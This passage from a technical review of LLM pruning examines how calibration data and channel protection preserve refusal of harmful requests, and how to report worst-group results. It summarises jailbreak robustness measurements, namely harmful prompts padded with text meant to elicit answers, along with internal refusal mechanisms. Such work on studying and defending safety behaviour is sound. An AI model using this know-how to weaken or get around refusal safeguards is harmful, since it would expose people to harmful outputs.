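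### Adding safety examples to the calibration set

If calibration text contains no unsafe requests, components that matter mainly for refusal can receive low scores. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested this in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* by removing half the weights from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Wanda. They calibrated once on ordinary instructions with safety-related ones filtered out, and once on harmful requests paired with a Llama 2 model's refusals.

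They then measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests that had extra text designed to provoke an answer. For Llama 2, the rate was 9% before pruning, 24% after pruning with calibration on ordinary instructions, and 13% after pruning with calibration on refusals. For Llama 3, the rates were 1%, 13% and 4%. Since Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, the improvement from calibrating on refusals must come from which weights it kept.

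Without the extra text, Llama 2 failed to refuse 17% of the same harmful requests whether or not calibration used refusals. For Llama 3, calibration on refusals lowered the failure rate from 4% to 1%. The calibration and test requests came from different parts of the same collection, so the benefit could be smaller for other kinds of unsafe request.

Chhabra and Khalili also looked for a mechanism. In the intact models, one direction in the residual stream distinguishes requests that the model refuses from those it answers. The pruned models still had such a direction, but in most of them its clearest version had moved to another layer or token position, which did not happen after quantisation. They link this kind of change to the weaker refusals. But position alone is a poor guide to how well refusal survives. In Llama 3, it stayed the same after calibration on ordinary instructions and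 moved after calibration on refusals, yet refusal survived better in the second case.

More calibration examples do not always help. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) varied the calibration set from 2 to 512 examples for a model that handles both images and text. Safety after pruning was best with around 64 examples and gradually declined with more. The paper suggests that larger sets also activate parts of the model unrelated to safety, which makes the safety-related parts harder to identify.

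### Protecting components needed for refusal

Another approach is to exempt certain components from pruning. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) do this with dynamic pruning, which means they choose the components to skip separately for each batch of prompts. Their components are channels, the individual numbers that enter certain weight matrices.

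The method first records how strongly each channel responds to general, harmless and harmful prompts. When new prompts arrive, a short trial run measures the channels again and checks whether the pattern is closer to the harmless or the harmful record. If it is closer to the harmful one, the method keeps the channels that respond most strongly to harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total, and fills the remaining places by ordinary importance score. (The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, but the description and diagram both specify this rule.)

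With 30% of its channels pruned, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of test prompts with this protection, 38% with the same pruning method without it, and 32% with random pruning. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B also refused more often with the protection than without it.

A higher refusal rate could mean only that the model had become more cautious about everything. The researchers therefore also measured how accurately the pruned models distinguished prompts to refuse from prompts to answer, taking the intact model's behaviour as correct. Protection raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.1% in Llama and from 82.0% to 85.8% in Qwen, so some of the extra refusals were probably appropriate. These figures come from the paper's table, and some figures in its text differ. The paper does not separately report how often the models refused harmless prompts.

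The method also assumes that the channels most active on harmful prompts are the ones needed for refusal. Some of these channels may only detect the prompt's topic, and less active channels can also matter for refusal. Ablating the protected channels one at a time would test the assumption more directly and might let the method protect fewer of them.

### Reporting the worst result beside the mean

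Kolluri and colleagues recommend choosing pruned speech models partly by the error rate of the worst-served group. Dhoka and colleagues do something similar for abilities. If $r_c$ is the share of its original score that a model keeps on ability $c$, and there are $k$ abilities, they report

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_c \min(r_c,1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_c r_c.$$

Capping each score at 100% of its original value keeps gains in one ability from offsetting losses in another when the scores are averaged. After retraining on 1 million tokens, Llama scored 149% of its original result on producing structured data but only 38% in mathematics, the lowest of the six abilities. The mean over all six is 94% without the cap and 82% with it.

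The worst group's result is noisier than the mean because it comes from fewer inputs and picks out whichever group happened to do badly. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups, and each group has 100 test questions, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74% through chance alone. Kolluri and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing only groups with at least 200 recordings and 30 minutes of speech. That rule also leaves out the smallest groups, including most of those in their Danish data, so protecting such groups requires collecting more test examples.

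A worst-group figure also covers only the groups someone thought to define. Hooker and colleagues looked for inputs on which the pruned and intact networks give different answers, which requires neither groups nor correct labels. People can then check whether those inputs share a topic, accent or type of request, and add more examples with that feature to the test.
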